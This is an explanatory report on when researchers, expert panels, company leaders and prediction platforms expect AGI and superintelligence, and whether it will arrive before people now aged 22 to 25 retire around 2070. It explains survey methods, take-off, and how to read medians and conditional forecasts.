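# When forecasters expect artificial superintelligence, and whether it will come before today's young workers retire

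## What is being forecast, and when do today's young workers retire?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. Many AI companies have a nearer goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes how AGI went in ten years from far-fetched speculation to something many of the largest AI organisations hope to build within the next decade.

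Estimates of when these machines might arrive come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of experienced forecasters, public prediction platforms and mathematical models. They differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions. A 23-year-old's retirement date is easier to estimate than the arrival of superintelligence.

### The 2070 mark

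People aged 22 to 25 in 2026 will turn 67 between 2068 and 2071, or around 2070. Sixty-seven is the normal retirement age in the United States for anyone born in 1960 or later, according to the Social Security Administration. The average across the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, is similar. The OECD's *Future retirement ages* projects that men who started work at 22 in 2024 and never take a break will reach the normal retirement age at 66.4 on average, around 2068. The average for women is 65.9.

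The year moves with the worker's age and with the country. An 18-year-old turns 67 only in 2075, a 30-year-old as early as 2063.

| Pension age | Where it applies | Aged 18 in 2026 | Aged 22 | Aged 25 | Aged 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | Luxembourg, Slovenia | 2070 | 2066 | 2063 | 2058 |
| 67 | United States, Germany | 2075 | 2071 | 2068 | 2063 |
| 68 | United Kingdom | 2076 | 2072 | 2069 | 2064 |
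| 70 | Denmark, under its 2025 law | 2078 | 2074 | 2071 | 2066 |
| 74 | Denmark, if the pension age keeps rising with life expectancy | 2082 | 2078 | 2075 | 2070 |

The British figure includes a rise that has not happened yet. Under current law, the state pension age goes from 66 to 67 between 2026 and 2028 and to 68 between 2044 and 2046. According to International Business Times UK's *UK State Pension Age Could Rise to 68 by 2037 Under Review*, a government review is considering whether to bring the rise to 68 forward to 2037–39. That would affect people who are now in their late forties and fifties. Someone aged 22 today will have a state pension age of 68 either way, unless a later government raises it further.

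Denmark shows how much higher a government might set the retirement age. In May 2025, the Danish parliament set it at 70 for everyone born after 1970 (Kaufmann, *Retirement in Europe*, 2025). Danish law also ties the age to life expectancy, and the OECD expects a Dane who started work at 22 in 2024 to have a retirement age of 74 if parliament keeps applying that link. The last row of the table uses 74 for every age group for simplicity, although the link would give an 18-year-old and a 30-year-old slightly different ages. It is unclear whether the age will rise that far. *Denmark raises retirement age to 70 by 2040* (Jagonews24, 2025) notes that the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, had said she was ready to review the system once the age reached 70.

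Many people will also retire before the normal age. The OECD puts the average early retirement age for this generation at 63.9, which the 22-to-25 group will reach between 2065 and 2068. So 2070 is a reasonable middle estimate, though many could retire several years earlier or later.

### What counts as superintelligence

The British mathematician Irving John Good described the idea in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. His argument is still part of the debate about what happens after human-level AI.

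In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a looser definition than Good's: an intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every field anyone cares about. Because of the word "nearly", a machine could fall short on a single task and still qualify, which Good's wording would not allow. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists this definition with a dozen or so related ones, including one that requires a machine to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

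None of this specifies how far "far" is. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes a threshold. Its ASI must exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. These margins are measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far a value lies from the average. If the best person in a field is four standard deviations above the median professional, an ASI must be eight above that person, or twelve above the median. If ability follows a bell curve, no human would be expected to reach that level, so the definition is exact but hard to test.

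Genewein and colleagues instead give an intuitive description of an ASI as more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. By this description, a machine that outperformed every individual physicist would not qualify if a big laboratory could still outperform it. They also warn that even a system far beyond human level might be unable to cure ageing or rebuild the planet's climate.

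AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, but its definition is even less settled. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring this with the cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, instead defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Press reports in December 2024 described an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. AI systems could easily meet these three standards at different times.

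Two further milestones come from surveys of AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when machines could take over every occupation completely. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median dates for the two milestones were 69 years apart. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the dates ought to be close together. Perhaps respondents imagined a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep for themselves whatever machines could do. 80,000 Hours also suspects that some respondents were not thinking the questions through.

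Suppose that in 2045 a company switches on a system that far outclasses every living mathematician, lawyer, engineer and novelist, but handles robots clumsily and cannot lay bricks or dress a wound. It is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, and it could be one by the AI Futures Project's, because the group's detailed version concerns jobs that people can do remotely. Since it cannot lay bricks, it is not HLMI and does not bring full automation of labour. It would also fail the best-known AGI question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, because the question's criteria include general robotic abilities. Conversely, 80,000 Hours observes that a model could meet those criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

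### Two questions in one

"Will there be superintelligence by 2070?" contains two separate questions. One is when AI reaches roughly human level. The other is how long the step from there to superintelligence takes, a period that forecasters call the take-off. The two combine like this:

P(ASI by 2070) = the sum, over every year *y* up to 2070, of P(human-level AI arrives in *y*) × P(take-off lasts no more than 2070 − *y* years, given arrival in *y*)

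Human-level AI in 2035 would leave 35 years for the take-off, enough that even a slow one might fit, while arrival in 2065 would leave only five. The formula needs its final clause because the length of the take-off may depend on when it starts. In the AI Futures Project's model, early arrival tends to be followed by a fast take-off. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, doubts this because computing power would have accumulated for decades before a late start.

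Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, an essay on a widely read blog, estimates the length of something close to the take-off. This is the gap between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI, though not necessarily a single AI, that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The essay gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than one year, 50% that it lasts less than four, and 75% that it lasts less than ten. On those odds, superintelligence by 2070 would have about a 75% chance if human-level AI arrived in 2060, and about a 50% chance if it arrived in 2066. Whether superintelligence arrives by 2070 would then depend mostly on when human-level AI arrives, though this would not hold if the take-off lasted thirty years.

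Most published forecasts nevertheless address only the first question. The AI Futures Project calls work on what follows the automation of AI research "even more nascent" than work on AGI dates, and its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that take-off gets far less attention despite being at least as important. This is probably partly because most tests measure AI against human performance, and trends on that scale give little information about what lies beyond its top. The start of a take-off may also be hard to identify, since *A Definition of AGI* found in October 2025 that AI systems were narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks. There is also little evidence about take-off speed. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected the following year to bring little data on it either way, and thought that disputes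 about how to model the process mattered more than the exact numbers fed into a model.

A date for AGI or HLMI is therefore at most part of a forecast for superintelligence. Treating it as the date for superintelligence assumes a take-off of zero years.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of this kind is a spread of probability over many years, and the single year in a headline is a summary of that spread. Different summaries of the same spread can lie far apart. Here is an invented forecaster's view of when superintelligence will arrive:

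| Year of arrival | Chance in each year | Total chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 5% |
| 2031 | 8% | 13% |
| 2032 | 12% | 25% |
| 2033 | 9% | 34% |
| 2034 | 6% | 40% |
| 2035 to 2039 | 2% | 50% |
| 2040 to 2070 | 1% | 81% |
| After 2070, or never | 19% in all | 100% |

The most likely year, or mode, is 2032, with a 12% chance. The median is 2039, the year by which the total probability reaches 50%. They differ because arrival cannot happen before today but can be delayed almost without limit, and the probability spread over distant years makes the median later without changing the mode.

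Real forecasts have the same shape. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding at a leading company by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, and the last two are more than fifty years apart.

In 2026, the AI Futures Project objected that newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Independent* had compared the most likely year from its older forecast with a median-based figure from its newer model, as if the two were the same kind of number. A reporter who made the same mistake with the invented forecaster, writing down the most likely year (2032) one year and the median (2039) the next, would conclude that the forecast had moved seven years later, even though the forecaster had not changed their mind.

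Quartiles show how spread out a forecast is. Here they are 2032, 2039 and 2064, the dates by which the total probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. (The one, four and ten years from *My AI Opinions* are quartiles of a duration instead of a date.) A confident forecaster's quartiles would be close together, and these are far enough apart to show very little confidence.

For a question about retirement, though, the most useful number is the probability by a given year, which is 81% by the end of 2070. Small changes in the retirement date hardly affect it. If the forecaster keeps adding one percentage point a year after 2070, the probability is 89% by 2078, when a Dane aged 22 today would reach a pension age of 74. Few published forecasts state a probability for 2070, so readers have to work it out from the dates on either side. How a question is asked can also matter. The AI Futures Project notes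 that researchers in the 2023 survey gave very different answers when asked for the probability by a fixed year than when asked for the year matching a fixed probability.

Many forecasts are also conditional, and leaving out the condition changes their meaning. Some panels give a median year on the assumption that the event happens before some cut-off. If the invented forecaster must assume arrival by the end of 2070, the 19% for "later or never" drops out. The median is then the year when the cumulative probability passes half of the remaining 81%, or 40.5%, which happens during 2035. That is four years earlier than the median without the condition, although the forecaster is no more optimistic about AI.

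Other forecasts assume that no government or company deliberately slows AI down. If the 81% depends on that assumption, a reader who thinks there is a 20% chance of a long slowdown, and a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2070 if one happens, would put the overall chance at 0.8 × 81% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 73%.

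## What do AI researchers and company leaders expect?

Since at least 1973, people have been asking AI researchers when they expect advanced AI. That year, the British computer scientist Donald Michie published a survey in which most respondents thought something like human-level machine intelligence would take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The best-known modern series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times. Between 2016 and 2024, its main forecast moved almost two decades earlier. Changing the wording of a question within a single survey can shift the forecast by even more.

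### Four surveys in eight years

In 2016, the survey team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Their combined forecast, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. For full automation of labour, the forecast was a 50% chance within 122 years.

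In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts put almost identical questions to recent authors from the same two conferences, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The median date for HLMI had moved by only about one year in six years. In October 2023, the group wrote to authors from six conferences and journals, offering them $50 each. The median in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

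The group collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. That count excludes respondents the group had invited by mistake. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports the new medians as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

| When AI Impacts asked | Whom it asked | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
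|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at 2 conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| June to August 2022 | Authors at 2 conferences | 738 (about 17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | Authors at 6 conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | Authors at 6 conferences and journals | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

Every HLMI date in the table falls before 2070, and every date for full automation falls after it. (Some accounts differ by a year or more. Portfolio, for instance, has 2059 for the 2022 survey.)

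In 2016, researchers expected HLMI in 45 years. By the end of 2024, they expected it in 18 years. Only eight years of that 27-year drop are explained by the passage of time. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, and researchers were probably reacting to those systems. AI Impacts also invited a wider group of people in 2023, which may have contributed. The latest answers are almost two years old, so they do not reflect what researchers have learned from the models of 2025 and 2026.

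Researchers' forecasts were less steady before 2022 than they appeared. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a different team's 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers. Those contacted for the first time gave a median of 2060, about the same as in 2016, even though they were asked about an easier milestone, machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks rather than every task. The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and their forecast as a group had moved from 2062 to 2076. Both results suggest that researchers do not have a precise date in mind.

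### From three guesses to one curve

The 2047 date in the 2023 survey was calculated from the responses, and perhaps few of the researchers would have named that year themselves. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents for the years by which the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks the other half for the chance that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

The group then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, which starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers determine how soon and how steeply it climbs. Finally, the group averages the height of all the curves at each date:

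F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

F₁(t) is the chance of HLMI within *t* years on the first researcher's curve, and *n* is the number of researchers. The published median is the date at which F(t) reaches 50%.

Three invented researchers show what the averaging does:

| | Chance by 2045 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 80% | 86% | 96% |
| Researcher B | 50% | 58% | 80% |
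| Researcher C | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| Average | 47% | 52% | 67% |

The average passes 50% in about 2048, a few years after B's median of 2045, because C's doubts lower it. By 2070 the average is 67%, though none of the three gives that probability. A and B think HLMI by then is likely or nearly certain, and C thinks it is unlikely.

The method has two weaknesses for estimates about 2070. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never happen. And the people who gave probabilities for fixed years gave none for dates more than 40 years away, which in the 2023 survey meant after 2063. Suppose one of them answered 10%, 19% and 34%. Those answers fit a gamma curve on which HLMI, if it has not yet arrived, has about a 1% chance of arriving each year. The curve reaches 39% in 2070 and 50% in 2089, but the respondent never gave an opinion about either year.

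### Why the wording moves the answer by decades

AI Impacts assigns the versions of a question at random, so the groups that answer different versions should have much the same beliefs. Large differences between their answers must then come mostly from the wording.

Researchers give different forecasts depending on whether they are asked for a year or a probability, although both questions should measure the same belief. One possible reason is that the questions give people different starting points. To name the year when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) becomes as likely as not, respondents must imagine it arriving and look for a date. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, they can start from the thought that it sounds far-fetched and give a small number. The fixed years in the probability question also suggest a range of sensible answers, while people who choose their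 own years can pick one two centuries away. AI Impacts averages both kinds of answer together, which prevents either wording from determining the result but cannot show which gets closer to what people believe.

The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations is much larger. In 2023, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from 1,714 respondents, and 2116 for full automation of labour, from 774 respondents, even though the two dates ought to be close together. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording explain part of it.

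There are arguments for both dates. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls HLMI a very high bar because it covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones. If respondents overlooked that and thought mainly of work at a computer, 2047 is too early for HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, but it may be a fair date for the kind of human-level AI that matters for superintelligence. Alternatively, thinking about whole occupations may have reminded respondents of difficulties they miss when they think about tasks in the abstract. In that case, the later date deserves more weight than it usually gets.

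*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 data, combines the two questions and gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. A straight line between those points gives 44% for 2070. This figure is rough because the true curve probably bends, but it is far lower than the 2047 headline suggests. The reanalysis recommends reporting two points like these instead of a single median year.

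### What researchers expect after human-level AI

None of these dates is for superintelligence. Few surveys have asked about it directly, and two of those that did asked how long after human-level AI it would arrive.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published the best known of the early surveys in 2016. They approached the 100 most-cited authors in AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and participants in three conferences on the philosophy of AI or on AGI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* reports that the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, and that the AGI groups gave the earliest dates. The median respondent also gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years, which would be by 2070 if human-level AI arrived in 2040.

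AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2023. It told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and asked how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow. The median answer among 282 researchers was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. But the question counted a machine as vastly better if it was either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A system that was no more capable than a good human lawyer, doctor or engineer but cost almost nothing to run would therefore qualify. Such a system would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense, so the 60% is probably somewhat too high for ASI.

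Combining these answers with the HLMI dates gives a rough probability of about 34% for superintelligence by 2070. In the latest survey, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, which would leave 28 years. A straight line between the two answers about superintelligence gives a 56% chance that it follows within that time, and multiplying 50% by 56% gives 28%. If HLMI has another 20% chance of arriving between 2043 and 2070, spread evenly over those years, the cases in which superintelligence still follows by 2070 add about 6 percentage points.

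So the researchers' answers imply about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence before today's young workers retire. This estimate is crude because it combines medians from different people in different years, and the 20% is an assumption. Replacing 2042 with 2098, the date for full automation, would make it much lower. The estimate also depends heavily on the slow take-off. Even if HLMI were certain to arrive in 2040, the median answer would give only a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2070. The Astral Codex Ten essay in the previous section gives a much faster take-off, with a 75% chance that a similar gap lasts less than ten years.

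Other answers in the 2023 survey make it harder to say what researchers think about take-off. AI Impacts described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% thought the chance was about even, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Yet another 298 people, asked how likely a dramatic speed-up in technological progress (for example, tenfold) was after HLMI, gave a median chance of 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. It is strange that researchers think a dramatic speed-up is more likely than vastly better machines, when the machines are supposed to cause the speed-up. Perhaps they think that many cheap human-level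 systems would be enough. They may also have answered hard questions quickly, and the groups were small and made up of different people for each question.

### Who chooses to answer

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey in December 2024 did not reply. If researchers who expect great things from AI were more likely to answer, the median forecasts will be too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

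Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts cannot make up much of the sample. Her team also looked up details of people who had not replied, and found that women responded at about 66% of the average rate and people with a first degree from Asia at about 84%. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others did, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast earlier. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 survey, that most groups responded at similar rates.

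These checks make a very large bias less likely, but they cannot rule out a moderate one. Sex and education are weak predictors of when someone expects HLMI. In her most direct test, Grace looked only at people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines, but she examined their answers about human extinction, not their forecast dates. She does not claim that the forecasts are reliable, and she points out that researchers disagree so widely that most of them must be quite far off.

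Portfolio reports that the survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. If these researchers expect HLMI earlier than academics do, the survey's median is later than the whole field's.

Two surveys from 2026 show that the answer depends heavily on who is asked. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in early November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This appears to be a survey by the technology publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, though some of those papers had not been peer reviewed.

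The Cybernews respondents gave much earlier dates than those in the AI Impacts surveys. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, says that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Together, about two-thirds expected AGI by 2031 or thought it already existed. AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a lower standard than HLMI because HLMI also includes physical work. The Cybernews respondents also answered almost two years later, so who took part does not fully explain the difference between the surveys.

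Cybernews defined superintelligence as AI considerably better than the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. Of those surveyed, 6% said it already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25 years. These groups make up less than half of the sample, so they do not give a median. Some of those who chose more than 25 years might still expect it by 2070, since 25 years from now is 2051. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French press report on the same survey, 70% thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough, compared with just over half for AGI. That answer is hard to turn into a date because a breakthrough could come next year or not for fifty years.

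Cybernews had only 103 respondents, so its figures are imprecise. The 6% who believe superintelligence already exists are about six people. Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, a result near 50% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

The other survey, from February 2026, covered people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety. Of these, 59 agreed to make their answers public. The middle half of their median dates for AGI ran from about 2032 to 2037. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the equivalent range for automating all tasks or occupations ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Some of that difference comes from the different milestones and the two years between the surveys. But people who don't expect AGI until the next century also have little reason to make a career of AI safety or attend a summit about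 it. The narrow range shows what people in this community think, but it is weak evidence that AGI will come in the 2030s, because many of them joined after accepting the same arguments.

AI Impacts' respondents are also a selected group, since people who expected little from AI would probably have chosen another field. But researchers can publish a machine learning paper without having any opinion about superintelligence, so theirs is the more useful sample for this question, despite its age and low response rate.

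### What company leaders say

The heads of AI companies have given some of the earliest dates. In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that systems that start to point to AGI were "coming into view". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that AI that matches or exceeds humans could come as early as 2026. Fortune (2025) quoted both in March and reported that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing.

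Neither statement is a median forecast. Altman gave no year, and Amodei's "as early as" refers to the early end of a range. Someone could say it while thinking the most likely date was several years later, so the 16-year gap between his 2026 and the survey's 2042 doesn't measure how much they disagree. Respondents to the first AI Impacts survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, so they could also have said that it might come as early as 2025. Whether Amodei's earliest date has come true depends on the definition, and about a fifth of the Cybernews respondents would say that it has.

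Company leaders have an obvious reason to sound confident, because a company that seems to be a few years from AGI can more easily attract the talented staff it needs and investors to pay for its data centres. They also risk little if their public predictions are wrong, since a claim that AGI could arrive "as early as" a certain date is almost impossible to disprove.

But unlike outsiders, they also see models before release, the results of internal tests, and how much of their own research AI is already doing. This helps them predict the next year or two. It helps much less with a forecast about 2070, because an unreleased model may show what the public will have in a few months but gives few clues about whether progress will stall in the 2040s or how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence will take.

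People in the industry do not all agree either. Gizmodo notes that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, described the excitement about AGI as "hypnosis". Both companies sell AI products, so a commercial interest in AI does not always lead to bold predictions. But they mostly sell software to other businesses and can make money from AI without AGI, while OpenAI and Anthropic have staked much more on AGI.

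The disagreement extends to researchers who do not speak for their companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth, although 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The company researchers may take explosive growth more seriously because they have inside knowledge, or because people who expect AI to transform the world soon have a good reason to work where it might happen. Many company researchers also own shares in their employers, which may also influence their views. Interviews cannot separate these explanations.

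Exaggeration by company leaders matters less to the retirement question than one might expect. If a leader predicts AGI for 2030 and is 20 years too early, AGI arrives in 2050, which leaves 20 years to reach superintelligence before today's young workers retire. The leaders' claims would badly mislead a young worker only if AGI is more than about four decades away, or if superintelligence follows it very slowly or not at all. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys give both possibilities a substantial chance, and the leaders' statements contain almost no evidence about either.

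## What do forecasting panels and prediction platforms expect?

AI Impacts surveys researchers every year or two. Forecasting panels question a fixed group of people much more often, and on prediction platforms anyone can revise a forecast at any time, so their forecasts are usually more up to date. In 2026, the best-known expert panel expected AGI around 2050, while users of the platform Metaculus expected it around 2030. Few panels or platforms ask about superintelligence itself.

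### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts that includes highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. FRI puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

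FRI asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing equivalent work. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms nine in ten of their colleagues. A system that outclassed nearly every lawyer and programmer but was only an average translator would fail. The definition doesn't require physical work, so a system could meet it without being high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which includes physical work.

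According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

These are forecasts of opinion, because FRI asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Experts might take several years to agree, especially if they need to see a system succeed in every office job, so AGI could arrive somewhat earlier than these dates suggest.

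In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which FRI first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that progress will not be rapid. After readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected, FRI corrected the post and its report. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because it asks for a probability directly.

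### What the panel's dates imply for 2070

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying by 80% removes the assumption:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2070 | about 79% | about 63% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The row for 2070 assumes that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the years from 2066 to 2099. If more of it falls in the earlier years, the chance by 2070 is slightly higher. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, so a headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 is about seven years too early.

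These percentages are approximate because the 80% and the 75% are medians of two separate sets of answers, and the person in the middle of one set may not be in the middle of the other. Three invented panelists show how much this can matter:

| | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2065, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Panelist B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
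| Panelist C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 75% | 40% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 60%, but the median panelist thinks the overall chance is 40%. If B and C swapped their answers in the second column, both medians and their product would stay the same, but B's overall chance would rise to 72% and C's would fall to 15%, so the median would become 71%. The 60% is right if the panelists who think AGI is more likely this century also expect it sooner, because the same panelist then gives the median answer to both questions. That seems plausible for the real panel, but the published medians aren't enough to confirm it.

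A forecast for superintelligence also has to allow for the take-off from AGI. If the take-off lasts two years, AGI must arrive by 2068 for superintelligence to arrive by 2070, and the panel's answers imply about a 62% chance of AGI by then. The chance falls to 53% with a ten-year take-off and 22% with a thirty-year one. The AI Impacts surveys implied about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by 2070, mainly because the researchers surveyed expected a slow take-off. The expert panel would give a much higher chance than those researchers only if it expected a faster take-off.

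The Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains no new date for AGI, so the medians of 2050 and 2047 describe what the panel thought in the spring of 2026.

### What Metaculus users expect

Metaculus, where anyone can take part, has two questions about the arrival of AGI, with quite different criteria.

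The easier question is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. As The Decoder explains, a weakly general AI should be able to do tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. It must solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, from a picture and without special training, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must have all the required skills and explain how it works.

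Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has stricter criteria. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask deliberately difficult questions and the participants can exchange text, images and audio. It must also have general robotic abilities, which neither weakly general AI nor FRI's definition of AGI requires.

A third question is about superintelligence. A user called casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long the first superintelligent AI will take to follow weak AGI. On 26 October 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus were:

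| Question | Forecasters | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | about 1,800 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| First general AI | about 1,900 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 357 | 8 months | 28 months | 117 months |

The first date in the table had already passed by then. Some users may think an existing system meets the criteria for weak AGI, or may not have updated old forecasts.

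Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner than they once did. In 2020, their median was about 50 years away, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In 2023, The Decoder reported that the median for weak AGI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. That shift of almost 17 years is larger than the one in the AI Impacts surveys over roughly the same period.

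Since then, the dates have moved in both directions. In December 2024, the median for weak AGI was December 2026, two years away. In June 2026, it was June 2028 on Metaculus, still two years away, but four months later it was September 2027, less than a year away. The median for the first general AI fell from January 2032 in December 2024 to April 2030 two months later. By February 2026 it had risen to April 2033, according to a copy of the forecast that Longterm Wiki kept. By October 2026 it had fallen to November 2030.

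Forecasters on the question by casens have also shortened the gap they expect between weak AGI and superintelligence, from a median of 42 months in November 2024 to 28 months in October 2026.

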